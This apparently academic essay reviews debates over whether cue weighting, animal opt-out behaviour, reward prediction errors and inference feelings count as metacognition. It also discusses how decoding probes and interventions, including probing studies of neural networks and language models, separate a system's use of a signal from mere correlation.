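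People can learn to reverse how they interpret fluency. They normally judge statements in high-contrast colours as more likely to be true. After a short training in which the high-contrast statements were false, Christian Unkelbach's participants began to treat easy reading as a sign of falsehood. They then did the same with black-on-white statements that felt easy only because they had seen them before. This transfer from one source of fluency to another suggests that fluency itself guided their judgments. Nothing comparable happens when the brain adds visual and tactile spikes. Nagel thinks that fading light shifts the weights and may also make a person's perception feel less fluent, but that this feeling plays no part in the shift.

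This disagreement is partly about the word "metacognition", and Nagel herself says that how broadly researchers use it is to some extent arbitrary. The 2014 definitions cover automatic processes and do not require a subsystem dedicated to evaluation, so the absence of a feeling or a monitor does not count against Shea and colleagues' claim. Nagel's term "by-product" is more contentious. If the brain's way of combining sight and touch persists because it gives better estimates, the effect of reliability on the weights is part of the reason it persists. But she has a good reason to hesitate over the population code. The adding stage produces an estimate of the ridge, and no state in the mechanism serves only to indicate how reliable vision is. Whether the height of a hill still represents that reliability depends on what the hill as a whole represents.

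### A probability in the content or in the manner

A weather forecaster can represent the chance of rain as 70%, or she can represent that it will rain and be 70% sure of it. The probability is part of what she represents in the first case, and part of how she represents it in the second. In *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, a commentary on Shea's 2018 book, Gross asks how one could tell which of these happens in perception. Shea's theory puts the probabilities in the content. Gross raises the alternative that they belong to the perceptual state's "attitude", something like a degree of belief.

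The visual hill might represent a distribution of possible heights for the ridge, centred on 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Or it might simply represent the ridge as 50 mm high, with a strength that determines how much it influences later processing. Neither would make the hill a metacognitive representation, because the probabilities in the distribution concern the ridge's height, and the strength of a representation is not itself represented. To be metacognitive, the hill would also have to represent something such as that the visual estimate of the ridge is reliable. Shea does think there is often good reason to treat uncertainty as a second-order content about one's own psychological states.

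In his reply to Gross, Shea suggests a test for perceptual states, which do not use concepts of probability. If the degree of match between the probabilities and the world systematically explains when behaviour succeeds and fails, the probabilities are in the content. Otherwise they belong to the manner of representation. Suppose sight has become noisy but the visual hill remains at 100 spikes. The brain gives sight far too much weight, and the mismatch explains why the person's estimates are so scattered, so by this test the reliability is in the content. But one can describe the mismatch equally well as too narrow a distribution of ridge heights or as an overestimate of vision's reliability, so the test gives no reason to prefer the metacognitive reading.

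Shea and Gross agree that different probabilities for different features of one object would also favour content. Combining senses may supply such cases, because the variance of visual estimates depends on the property a person is judging. Ernst and Banks note that vision usually dominates judgements of size and shape, while vision and touch influence judgements of roughness almost equally. If a single visual state represented the ridge's height precisely and its roughness vaguely, one overall strength of representation could not account for both.

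A case in which certainty changes while probabilities stay the same would be more helpful. Shea imagines a system that at first assigns equal probabilities to six options because it has no information about them. After many samples it still assigns one-sixth to each, but it has become fairly certain that these probabilities are right. Since its uncertainty has fallen while the probabilities have not changed, the uncertainty must be something additional to them. Shea says it could still be either a manner of representing or a second-order content. He knows of no actual perceptual system that works like this, and he takes seriously the possibility that the distinction between manner and content has no determinate application to perception.

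### What would separate the mechanisms

Experiments can reveal more about the mechanisms than about these labels. To test for a context rule, a researcher can change the reliability of sight while keeping the usual cues to it constant, for instance by blurring a person's vision in a bright room. If the weights don't change, the brain was relying on the light. Ernst and Banks varied the noise within one apparatus, so a rule based on the room's lighting cannot explain their result. A rule triggered by visibly scattered dots could still explain it, but the observers would have needed to have that rule already, because they received no feedback during the experiment.

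Distinguishing a separate variance variable from a population code requires access to the brain. If the brain uses a separate variable, a researcher could in principle alter it and shift the weights without changing the neurons that respond to the seen height. If it uses a pure population code, she could shift the weights only by changing the visual or tactile activity itself. Behaviour when the two senses conflict strongly might also help. Ernst and Banks kept the difference between the senses to 11% or less, and they suggest that the brain may disregard one sense altogether when the difference is larger. A stage that only adds spikes always combines both senses, so disregarding one would require a further process that registers the disagreement.

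Knowing whether the signal that sets the weights also has other uses would help most in resolving the dispute between Nagel and Shea and colleagues. Suppose the person can bet that the ridge is taller than 52 mm or take a smaller sure reward. If the same signal makes her rely less on sight and take the sure reward more often, it partly meets Nagel's requirement that information about one subsystem serve as input to another. A variance variable allows this, and so does a population code, because the process that controls whether she bets could take the height of the visual hill as a direct input.

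Studies of confidence give some reason to expect a link between weighting a signal and representing its reliability. In *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) used moving visual patterns to study how strongly an irrelevant cue in one sense affects a judgment in another. They found that the cue's influence followed people's confidence in it and not their accuracy. This challenges the standard assumption that the weights depend on whatever governs performance. Samaha, Dou and Pilipenko point out in *Confidence Shapes Multisensory Integration* that the usual way of estimating a sense's reliability, from how well people discriminate with it, relies on this assumption.

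Other results suggest that weighting and confidence are at least partly separate. In *Multimodal metaperception*, participants had to base their confidence on vision alone while it conflicted with another sense. The best explanation of their ratings was that confidence drew on the evidence from each sense separately, even after perception had fused the two. In *Audiovisual Integration Follows Different Rules for Perceptual and Metacognitive Decisions*, Porte, Mazor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to people's decisions about whether a sight or sound was present and to their response times. The model predicted their confidence about each sense, but not their overall confidence that something had been there.

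None of these studies establishes that one variable drives both. Even Gao and colleagues' finding fits Nagel's picture, in which a common cause affects the weights and the feeling of certainty independently. To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the candidate signal directly, without changing the stimulus. If raising the visual hill made an animal rely more on sight and also opt out less often, the two would share a signal. If only the weights changed, opting out would depend on something else.

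## Is a used reliability signal about the cognitive process or about the world?

A monkey could use one signal both to rely less on its eyes and to decline a hard question, even if the signal represents only that the stimulus is ambiguous or that food is unlikely. Such a signal is an object-level representation because it represents nothing about the monkey, and the behaviour it guides is not metacognitive.

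### Two readings of opting out

*Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan's commentary on Proust's 2013 book, describes a task in which an animal has to touch the longest of nine lines. A correct answer earns the best reward, a wrong answer brings a penalty such as a delay, and a separate key lets the animal opt out for a smaller reward. Rhesus macaques and dolphins have used the opt-out key well in tasks with this structure, while capuchin monkeys and pigeons have been unable or unwilling to do so.

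Suppose a monkey has to pick the longest line and gets three pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong answer and two for opting out. Answering is then better than opting out only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. When one line is clearly the longest and the monkey has a 95% chance of choosing it, answering earns 2.85 pellets on average. When the two longest lines are nearly equal and the chance is 55%, answering earns 1.65, and the monkey opts out.

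On the metacognitive reading, the monkey opts out because it represents its perception of the lines as unreliable. On the object-level reading, it opts out because it represents that a particular line has a 55% chance of being the longest and that touching it is worth less than two sure pellets. These representations are about the lines and pellets, not the monkey's perception of them. Both readings predict the same choice on every trial.

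There are simpler object-level readings too. The monkey might have learnt to press the key whenever the two longest lines are close in length. To test for this, researchers switch to a new kind of stimulus that the animal has never associated with the key, as Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace did in 2007. For example, the monkey might now have to judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. What it does on the first few dot patterns depends on what has been guiding it:

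| What the monkey represents | Prediction for the first dot patterns |
|---|---|
| The two longest lines are nearly equal | It does not opt out selectively, because there are no lines |
| Food is unlikely if it answers | It opts out of hard patterns if it estimates the chance of food from the current evidence, but not if it learnt that chance separately for each stimulus |
| This trial is difficult | It opts out of hard patterns |
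| Its perception is unreliable | It opts out of hard patterns |

Immediate transfer therefore counts against a learnt rule about lines, but three of the four readings can predict it. The psychologist Josef Perner drew attention to the reading on which the animal judges that a trial is difficult. That judgment depends on the animal's own abilities, but Perner points out that many judgments nobody would call metacognitive also depend on whoever makes them. For example, whether a room seems hot depends on the person in it, but the judgment "this room is hot" is about the room.

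### Carruthers's first-order explanation

Peter Carruthers has developed the object-level reading into a general account of how animals behave in these tasks. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he endorses the psychologist David Smith and colleagues' critique of explanations by simple conditioning, but he objects that Smith and colleagues conflate two meanings of "metacognition". One covers any process under executive control, and the other covers only processes that represent mental states. A monkey that weighs its options, holds back a response and chooses the safer key is exercising executive control, but it does not follow that the monkey represents its own mind.

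Carruthers (2008) explained opting out by degrees of belief and desire. The monkey believes to some degree that a line is the longest and wants the pellets to some degree, and together these determine the strength of each possible action. Carruthers added a gatekeeping mechanism that delays the response when two actions are about equally strong and leads the animal to look again or find another option. The main argument for this account is that it explains opting out without adding a further layer of representation. The beliefs and desires are about lines and food, and an animal needs such states anyway to act sensibly.

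Carruthers's account is less clearly first-order than it looks, because its gatekeeping mechanism responds to a conflict between the animal's own tendencies to act. Shea and colleagues use the representation of conflict between actions as an example of metacognition. Carruthers can answer that tendencies of nearly equal strength might trigger the delay without anything representing that they are nearly equal, much as two people pushing equally hard on opposite sides of a door keep it still. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, rejects a return to associationist explanations and also denies that metacognition is Carruthers's gatekeeping mechanism.

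Carruthers extends the account to feelings. In a 2012 chapter, he and Brendan Ritchie treat an animal's uncertainty as an emotion that makes an option unattractive. An animal's fear of a snake depends on processes inside the animal, but the fear is about the snake and moves the animal away from it. Similarly, a feeling of uncertainty could arise because the evidence is poor and yet be a bad feeling about touching the line. Carruthers gives a similar account of curiosity, which he calls basic questioning. On this view, a curious animal is in a state whose content is a question about the world, such as where the food is, and this state makes it search without its having to represent that it lacks knowledge.

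Carruthers has since allowed that some metacognition does not require concepts of mind. Shea counts him and his colleague David Williams among those who accept that a representation can be about another representation without being conceptual. In their work on model-free metacognition, which does not draw on a model of how minds work, they argue that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content *unknown*. They also argue that decisions about mental effort depend on a signal representing how far the animal's executive resources are engaged. Many animals besides humans make such decisions. Carruthers and Shea now agree that such representations are possible in animals, but disagree about which signals have metacognitive content.

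### Proust on evaluation without self-representation

Proust agrees with Carruthers that an animal can opt out without thinking about its mind. But she still counts opting out as metacognition, because she defines metacognition by its function, the control and monitoring of one's own cognitive activity. She thinks that requiring it to involve representing mental states as such would settle a scientific question by definition. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls metacognition without such representation procedural metacognition.

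Proust's main example is the feeling that one knows a name that one cannot yet recall. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people can have this feeling strongly whether the fragments that come to mind are right or wrong, which suggests that it does not come from inspecting the memory itself. In Koriat's explanation, it comes from features of the search, such as how quickly something comes to mind and how many alternatives the question activates. Proust calls this the vehicle theory in *How does metacognition work?*, where "vehicle" means the physical activity that carries a thought, as opposed to what the thought is about. On this theory, the brain learns that certain patterns of activity tend to precede success, and these patterns produce a feeling that guides what the person does next. She also cites neural recordings from rats as evidence for such cues.

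The brain can keep adjusting such feelings even when nobody tells the person whether she was right. Proust describes a model of learning in which the brain compares its current confidence with the confidence it has come to expect. If a person expects to be 70% confident on a certain kind of question and is 90% confident, the 20-point difference can serve as a teaching signal in place of a reward.

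Studies of children support the claim that opting out doesn't depend on understanding minds. Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken taught three-year-olds pairs of items and then let them skip questions in a recognition test. When the children later had to answer every question, they did better on the ones they had chosen to answer before than on the ones they had skipped. In another study, by Stéphane Bernard, Proust and Fabrice Clément, three-year-olds opted out sensibly in a visual task, and their success did not correlate with performance on false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian asked children of about three and a half to rate their confidence on a row of smiley faces. The ratings were no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but the children looked longer at the confident faces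 when they had remembered correctly.

Kristen Lyons and Simona Ghetti found that opting out and verbal reports followed parallel patterns in children aged three to five, but they had first taught the children to put their feelings of uncertainty into words. The evidence as a whole counts against the idea that an animal or child must attribute a mental state to itself to opt out. It is consistent with Carruthers's first-order explanation, which also predicts that children could opt out before they understand belief.

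Proust and Carruthers disagree about monitoring. She objects that he and Ritchie treat the animals' behaviour purely as a matter of appetite, whereas she thinks the animals also predict whether their own perceiving or remembering will succeed. The novelist Scott Bakker challenged her on this in the comments on *How does metacognition work?*. Darkness makes people slow down or turn on a light, so it makes their behaviour sensitive to how well they can see. He asked why darkness should not then count as metacognitive, and what evidence could decide whether a signal concerned "quality of visual cognition" or "quality of light conditions".

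Proust replied that a person can evaluate her vision in the dark, and only the evaluation is metacognitive. A person can learn to press a light switch when it is dark without assessing how likely she is to misperceive anything. Squinting expresses metacognitive monitoring because its purpose is to obtain better information, but the narrowing of the pupil in bright light does not, because in her view its purpose is to protect the eye. Proust thinks neuroscience should in principle be able to discover which procedure a brain is using. Her examples show that function can separate some cases, but they help less with opting out, where avoiding error and obtaining food are both plausible functions of the same signal.

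### Langland-Hassan's criticism of Proust

Langland-Hassan raises the same problem using Perner's reading. Proust follows the psychologist Robert Hampton in requiring that an animal's responses in these tasks not depend on an association with an environmental cue. Langland-Hassan asks whether the difficulty of a trial is such a cue. If it is, existing experiments do not meet the requirement. If it is not, Proust needs to explain how difficulty differs from a cue like the heat of a room, and Langland-Hassan finds no explanation in her book.

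Langland-Hassan makes a similar point about Proust's model of the underlying mechanism. In this model, one process accumulates evidence for each answer until the evidence reaches a threshold, and a second process adjusts the threshold based on past successes and failures. If a monkey often errs when it answers as soon as the evidence favours one answer by five units, the second process might raise the threshold to eight. Proust thinks this second process regulates confidence. Langland-Hassan replies that we could equally describe it as setting how difficult a question may be before the monkey stops answering it. On that description, the whole mechanism concerns the task.

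He also objects to the claim that feelings represent neural properties of the vehicle. Proust's model is computational, so a system made of different material could implement it. Later stages should therefore evaluate something that such a system would share, which rules out properties specific to neurons. This is a good objection to the word "neural", but Proust could drop the word and keep the theory. The time that a search takes and the number of answers competing in it are properties of a cognitive process, and a system without neurons could have them too. On the 2014 definitions, a feeling that represented them would therefore be a metacognitive representation, even if it represented nothing about the content of the memory.

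Langland-Hassan thinks Proust might be wise not to claim that the feelings represent the content of other mental states. If representing such content without concepts were enough for metacognition, he argues, metacognition would be everywhere. Even swatting a fly would be metacognitive, because the brain controls movement partly by predicting the sensory results of an action and comparing the prediction with what happens. He adds in a footnote that the issue is more delicate than this makes it seem.

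Langland-Hassan's own proposal accepts the object-level reading and gives it a role in self-knowledge. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people can find out what they believe by thinking about the world. For example, a person can decide whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. But this procedure doesn't explain how she knows that she has no opinion about the weather in San Francisco, since she can't learn that from any fact about San Francisco. Langland-Hassan suggests that she follows a rule: if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer. A monkey that detects difficulty can tell when the rule applies, but it would need a concept of uncertainty or ignorance to form the belief the rule calls for.

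This explains why opting out matters to the study of metacognition even if the monkey represents only the task. It also implies that opting out is a component of metacognition rather than an instance of it, which Proust does not accept. She considers the kind of self-knowledge Evans describes to be shallow and merely verbal.

### Shea's test and the reward prediction error

Shea argues that a signal can be about another representation even in an animal that has no concept of a mind. He counts a state as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation. A representation's correctness condition is what has to be true for it to be correct. For the belief that the kettle is on, the condition is that the kettle is on.

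A state meets Shea's condition only if its correctness depends on what another representation represents. Suppose someone writes two notes about an old map, one that it is on yellow paper and the other that it places the river too far east. Only the second note's correctness depends on what the map represents. Shea offers the condition as sufficient, so a state that fails it could still be metacognitive. A representation of how long a memory search took, for instance, could fail it and still represent a property of a cognitive process.

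Shea's main example is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that an animal receives and the reward it expected. A simple learning rule uses this difference to improve the expectation:

V_new = V_old + α(r − V_old)

Here V_old is the reward the animal expects from an action before the trial, r is the reward it receives, and V_new is its expectation afterwards. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one trial changes the expectation. The part in brackets, r − V_old, is the reward prediction error. Suppose a monkey expects 4 drops of juice from pressing a lever, receives 10, and has a learning rate of 0.2. The error is 10 − 4 = +6, and the new expectation is 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 drops.

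Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to carry such a signal. Shea draws on recordings that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. When a monkey received juice without warning, the neurons fired in a burst. When a light or sound regularly came about a second before the juice, they fired in a burst at the light or sound and did not respond to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped when it was due. These results show that the neurons were not simply responding to reward.

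Shea's test applies to the error of +6 as follows:

1. The stored expectation of 4 drops is an object-level representation, and it is correct if pressing the lever yields 4 drops on average.
2. The error signal is correct if the reward just received exceeds the expected amount by 6 drops.
3. Whether this is so depends on what the stored expectation represents. Knowing where the brain stores it, or how fast the neurons involved are firing, would not be enough.
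4. A property of another representation, its content, therefore figures in the correctness condition of the error signal, and the signal passes the test.

Shea thinks the signal also has the imperative content that the expectation should go up or down in proportion to the error. None of this requires the monkey to have a concept of expectation or error. He reports such signals in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects. If he is right, metarepresentation is common among animals.

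### Is the error only about reward?

One can reply that the error concerns only two amounts of juice, the amount received and the amount expected. On this deflationary reading, a signal of +6 means that the monkey received 6 drops more than the lever usually gives. That would be a fact about the lever and the juice, and the signal's correctness condition would not involve any representation.

Shea's account of the content gives him an answer, because he holds that the error compares the feedback with the animal's own representation of the average reward, even if that representation is wrong. Suppose the lever yields 12 drops on average, but the monkey expects 4 and receives 10. The error is again +6, although the reward was 2 drops less than the lever's average. The signal is therefore incorrect on the deflationary reading, even though it worked as it should and moved the expectation from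 4 to 5.2, closer to the true average. Shea's reading makes the signal correct, which helps to explain why the expectation improved.

A defender of the deflationary reading could instead claim that the signal means "6 drops more than 4", with the number 4 supplied by the circumstances. But the same signal of +6 occurs when a monkey expects 10 drops and receives 16. The two occasions share the size of the gap between the reward and what the monkey expected. The claim also leaves out what the signal does. The error signal that helps a person keep her balance corrects the tilt of her body, whereas the reward prediction error corrects a stored expectation, which is useful because expectations can be wrong. The metarepresentational reading explains this use better, though someone who, like Egan, doubts that explanations need content at all could describe the whole process as subtraction followed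 by an adjustment.

Even if Shea is right, a single reward prediction error does not represent how reliable an expectation is. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* says that, on his view, the signal indicates the inaccuracy of an estimate of expected reward. But suppose the lever yields 4 drops on average, and the monkey expects 4 but receives 10 by luck. The error is +6 although the expectation was accurate. To find out how reliable its expectations are, a brain would have to do something more, such as recording the size of its errors over many trials.

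Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman point to evidence that dopamine signals errors in predictions about sensory events as well as about reward. This would change which expectations the signal is about, but it would not obviously weaken Shea's argument, because an error in a sensory prediction also depends on what the brain predicted.

Langland-Hassan's worry about fly-swatting applies here, since the brain also learns from errors in its predictions about movement. Shea accepts much of this consequence, allowing in *Concept-metacognition* that metacognition may extend to quite low-level processes that many animals share. The comparison with balance suggests where he could draw a limit. An error that only corrects the path of the arm need not be about a representation, while one that corrects the brain's predictions about the arm is a better candidate.

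### What the test implies for opting out

The same method can narrow down what a monkey's opt-out signal represents. Suppose eye drops blur the monkey's vision, so that it has only a 55% chance of finding the longest line even though the lines differ greatly in length. The monkey does well if it opts out. The content that the monkey's perception is unreliable would be correct and would explain this success, whereas the content that the two longest lines are nearly equal would be incorrect and so would not explain it.

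This also suggests an answer to Perner. The trial with the eye drops is difficult only for this monkey and easy for others. If "difficult" means difficult for monkeys in general, the signal is incorrect and doesn't explain why opting out is the better choice. If it means difficult for this monkey, the signal is correct because the monkey is likely to get the lines wrong, and being wrong is a property of a representation. Whether a room is too hot can also vary from person to person, but that depends on their bodies, not on whether they represent anything correctly.

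The eye drops don't rule out the reading in terms of food, since they do make food unlikely if the monkey answers. A faulty food dispenser would be a better test. If the monkey's vision is clear but the dispenser fails after half of the monkey's correct answers, answering earns about 1.4 pellets on average, and opting out is again the better choice. A signal that represents food as unlikely should be strong in both situations and have similar effects. A signal that represents perception as unreliable should be strong only when vision is blurred. It could then lead the monkey to move closer to the screen, which helps with blurred vision but not with a faulty dispenser.

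Shea treats this kind of behaviour as a reason to assign metacognitive content. Uncertainty leads people to get a better view, ask someone or think for longer, while certainty leads them to stop exploring and decide. In his view, a feeling that plays this role seems to be about certainty or uncertainty, and playing the role may be part of what gives the feeling that content.

Carruthers still has a reply, because a monkey that represents a 55% chance that a certain line is the longest also has a reason to move closer. Shea acknowledges that there will often be a rival object-level explanation like this, but argues, citing Carruthers's 2008 paper, that in many cases it becomes implausibly complicated. For a single choice between a line and a key, the object-level explanation is simple. It is harder to defend if one signal makes the animal look again at lines, search its memory for longer and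 learn less from what it has just seen, because the explanation then needs a separate set of probabilities for each task. Reduced learning would be especially good evidence, because a signal that lowered the learning rate whenever vision was blurred would be changing how much one representation affected another, much as the reward prediction error changes an expectation.

### A feeling about one's own inferences

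In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea extends his view to reasoning. He starts with an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, in which a highly strung man finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun". The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the second does not seem to him to follow. Shea asks what makes this different from ordinary reasoning, where the conclusion does seem to follow.

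Boghossian answers that the thinker takes the conclusion to follow from the premises, and he understands this as a background belief. Shea finds this too intellectual, because young children and animals may reason without having concepts such as "follows from". A fully conscious belief of this kind could also lead to a regress, because it would be one more premise, and the person may then need a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion. Hilary Kornblith instead distinguishes reasoning from mere reaction by its flexibility, but Shea objects that this leaves out how the inference seems to the person.

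Shea proposes that a feeling of reliability or unreliability accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. For example, someone may know that if a card is green at the top, then it is red at the bottom. When she learns that a card is green at the top, she concludes at once that it is red at the bottom. The inference from *not* red at the bottom to not green at the top is equally valid but usually less fluent, and Shea suggests that it feels less reliable. The premises trigger both the inference and the feeling. The feeling then influences whether she accepts the conclusion, how confident she is in it and whether she stops to think.

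Experience adjusts the feeling. Most people would readily move from "some things are red" to "there is a set of all and only the red things". Philosophy students become more hesitant to use this pattern of inference when they learn that applying it without restriction leads to contradictions. Shea expects that disappointed expectations and other people's reactions have similar effects.

Shea gives the feeling that accompanies an inference the correctness condition that *this transition is reliable*, meaning that the conclusion is likely to be correct if the premises are. This passes his test, because whether a step leads from correct premises to correct conclusions depends on what the premises and the conclusion represent. An object-level reading is also harder to find than it was for opting out, because the same feeling can accompany inferences about cards, whales and sets, and so has no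 constant subject matter in the world. Nor does Shea take the feeling to be about how likely the conclusion is to be true. He distinguishes it from the "feeling of rightness" that psychologists have studied, which attaches to conclusions. If a step feels reliable but its conclusion seems absurd, a person may go back and doubt the premises. With only a single feeling about the conclusion, she would not know where to look for the mistake.

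The proposal is more speculative than the argument about reward prediction errors. Experiments on reasoning have mostly measured people's confidence in a conclusion, not their feeling about the step that led to it. They show that people are more confident in conclusions that follow validly, as we would expect if a feeling about the step contributed to their confidence. But validity could also raise confidence without such a feeling, for instance by making the conclusion come to mind more easily. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how reliable a pattern of inference seems while keeping its conclusions equally plausible and equally quick to come to mind.

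## How can an experiment tell use from correlation?

An experimenter has to know that some process in the animal responds to a signal before asking whether the signal is about the animal's perception or about the food. Showing that the animal opts out at the right times isn't enough to establish this.

### The formal difference

Let S be the signal, A whether the answer is correct, and B what the system does next, such as answering or opting out. The signal carries metacognitive information if the chance of being correct differs with its value:

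P(A = correct | S = high) ≠ P(A = correct | S = low)

Use concerns what the system would do if an experimenter set the signal herself. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(S = high) means that she forces the signal to be high, whatever its usual causes are doing. If E is the evidence that the system has about the question, use requires at least that:

P(B = opt out | do(S = low), E) ≠ P(B = opt out | do(S = high), E)

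The experimenter has to change the reliability signal while keeping the evidence fixed, because changing the evidence, such as by showing a fainter line, lowers the signal but also changes much else in the brain. In a population code, the same spikes carry both the estimate and its reliability, so the most an experimenter can do is lower the peak of activity without shifting its position.

A difference in behaviour still does not show that the system uses the signal as a guide to reliability. Making the neurons noisier would make a person's grasp more variable even if no process in her brain took the variance as input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields understand representation, gives the example of a region in the frog's brain that responds to moving dark spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey. Biologists have known about this causal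 role for decades and still debate what the activity represents. If a system uses a signal as a guide to reliability, lowering the signal should make the system opt out, check or wait more often, and the effect should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

### Four agents with the same signal

In the earlier table of 100 judgments about lines, small variance counts here as a high signal. The signal is high on 50 trials, where 90% of judgments are correct, and low on the other 50, where 60% are correct. In this example, the lines are all faint on low-signal trials and all clear on high-signal trials. Four agents make these same judgments, and each opts out of 50 trials.

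| The agent opts out when | Correct among the trials it answers | Opt-outs if an experimenter forces the signal low on all 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A coin lands heads | 75% | 50 |
| The signal is low | 90% | 100 |
| The line is faint | 90% | 50 |
| The signal is high | 60% | 0 |

The signal carries the same information in all four agents, including the one that tosses a coin. One measure is Shannon's mutual information, the average amount by which learning the signal reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. That uncertainty is 0.81 bits without the signal and 0.72 bits with it, so the signal carries about 0.09 bits.

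Until the experimenter intervenes, the agent that opts out of faint lines behaves exactly like the one that reads the signal. The agent in the last row meets the formal condition, because its behaviour depends on the signal. But it does not use the signal as a guide to reliability, since it answers the trials on which it is most likely to be wrong. An animal might behave this way if easy trials bored it.

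### Decoding

The weakest test, which all four agents would pass, is to decode the signal. A researcher records activity on many trials, uses it to fit a statistical model (called a decoder or probe) that predicts whether each answer is correct, and checks the model's predictions on new trials.

Baker and colleagues separate several questions that researchers can confuse when they interpret a decoder: whether information is present in the brain, whether it is useful, whether it is easy to extract, and whether it affects behavior. A rat's brain may carry information about the texture of a maze's walls, which doesn't help the rat find the way out. The retina carries very useful information about which object a person is looking at, but later stages of vision must process it heavily before a simple decoder can extract it. Information can also be useful and easy to extract without affecting what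 the animal does. On Baker and colleagues' account, a successful linear decoder, which takes only a weighted sum of the activity, establishes that the system could use the information but not that it does.

A decoder's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent or unused. In the line example, if each neuron is as likely to fire too fast as too slowly, a weighted sum of the five rates has the same average whether the rates are scattered or close together. A linear decoder would then have an AUROC of 0.5, even though a process that squared the deviations could easily estimate the variance.

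The decoder may also have learnt the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they made up a task, which they called a control task, by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. Nothing about English could help with these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one:

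| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe look equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, the successive stages of its processing. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

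Later papers criticised the random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the task is a poor match for the real one and rewards memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although a different check had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success with random tags must come entirely from the probe. Even a perfect control task would show only that the information was in the model and not in the probe, which doesn't establish that the model used it.

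Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared use with correlation in a network trained to count black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches, keeps separate activity for each patch, and collects information for its answer in a summary state. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from the patch and summary states. They also used activation patching, copying activity from the network's processing of one image into its processing of another, to see whether the answer changed.

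In the last layers, probes read the count from patches containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the activity of those patches had no effect on the answer. Probes did much worse on the same patches in the middle layers, yet when Huang and Chang copied the activity for one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape, the network's answer changed from one to two. The summary state also became easy to decode several layers before replacing it affected the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the network had already moved the count out of the patches by the last layers and no longer used what remained there, but they call this interpretation preliminary.

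Work on much larger models has found similar gaps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe for whether a language model treats a statement as true and breaks it down into the features it draws on. Removing the features that best matched the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how active they were. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe worked throughout the first 16 layers of one model, but interventions had their largest effect at just one of those layers. Probes can therefore narrow down the candidate signals, but only an intervention can confirm that the system uses one of them.

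### Predicting behaviour while the stimulus stays the same

A stronger test is to show a monkey the same line repeatedly and check whether the signal predicts what the monkey does. Firing rates vary from one showing to the next. If the monkey opts out on 40% of showings when the signal is low and 10% when it is high, the line's faintness can't explain the difference, because the line never changed. The agent that goes by faintness would opt out equally often in both cases.

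A lapse in attention could still explain the result if it lowered the signal and separately made the monkey more inclined to opt out. The decision might also affect the signal, since a monkey that has already decided to opt out may stop looking carefully. Measuring the signal before the opt-out key appears makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the monkey may expect the key.

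### Matching accuracy while confidence differs

An experimenter can better distinguish use from correlation by changing confidence without changing accuracy. *Visual Metacognition* (Rahnev, 2021) reviews many cases in which the two diverge. One explanation is that people base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the answer they chose and neglect the evidence against it. An experimenter could therefore strengthen the evidence for both answers in one of two conditions, so that people are right 75% of the time in each but feel surer in the one with stronger evidence. If they opt out less in that condition, their opting out follows their confidence rather than their chance of being right. The same logic applies to Gao and colleagues' finding about the weights given to different senses.

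In this design the signal is misleading and the behaviour goes wrong too, which a mere correlation between the signal and accuracy would not predict. But the two conditions contain different stimuli, so people might have learnt to answer whenever the display is vivid, without any process estimating how reliable their perception is.

Matching accuracy also guards against finding differences in metacognition where there are none. Rahnev cites a study in which Christopher Hertzog and colleagues matched older and younger adults' performance on a memory task. The researchers concluded that the apparent age difference in metacognition was a by-product of the difference in memory.

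### What meta-*d*′ adds

When researchers can't match accuracy, they often correct for it with meta-*d*′, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that a stimulus produces an internal activation that varies randomly from trial to trial. *d*′ is the distance between the average activations for two kinds of stimulus, divided by the standard deviation of the activation. An ideal observer is more confident the further the activation lies from the boundary between the two answers. Meta-*d*′ is the value of *d*′ at which the ideal observer's confidence ratings would best fit a person's actual ratings.

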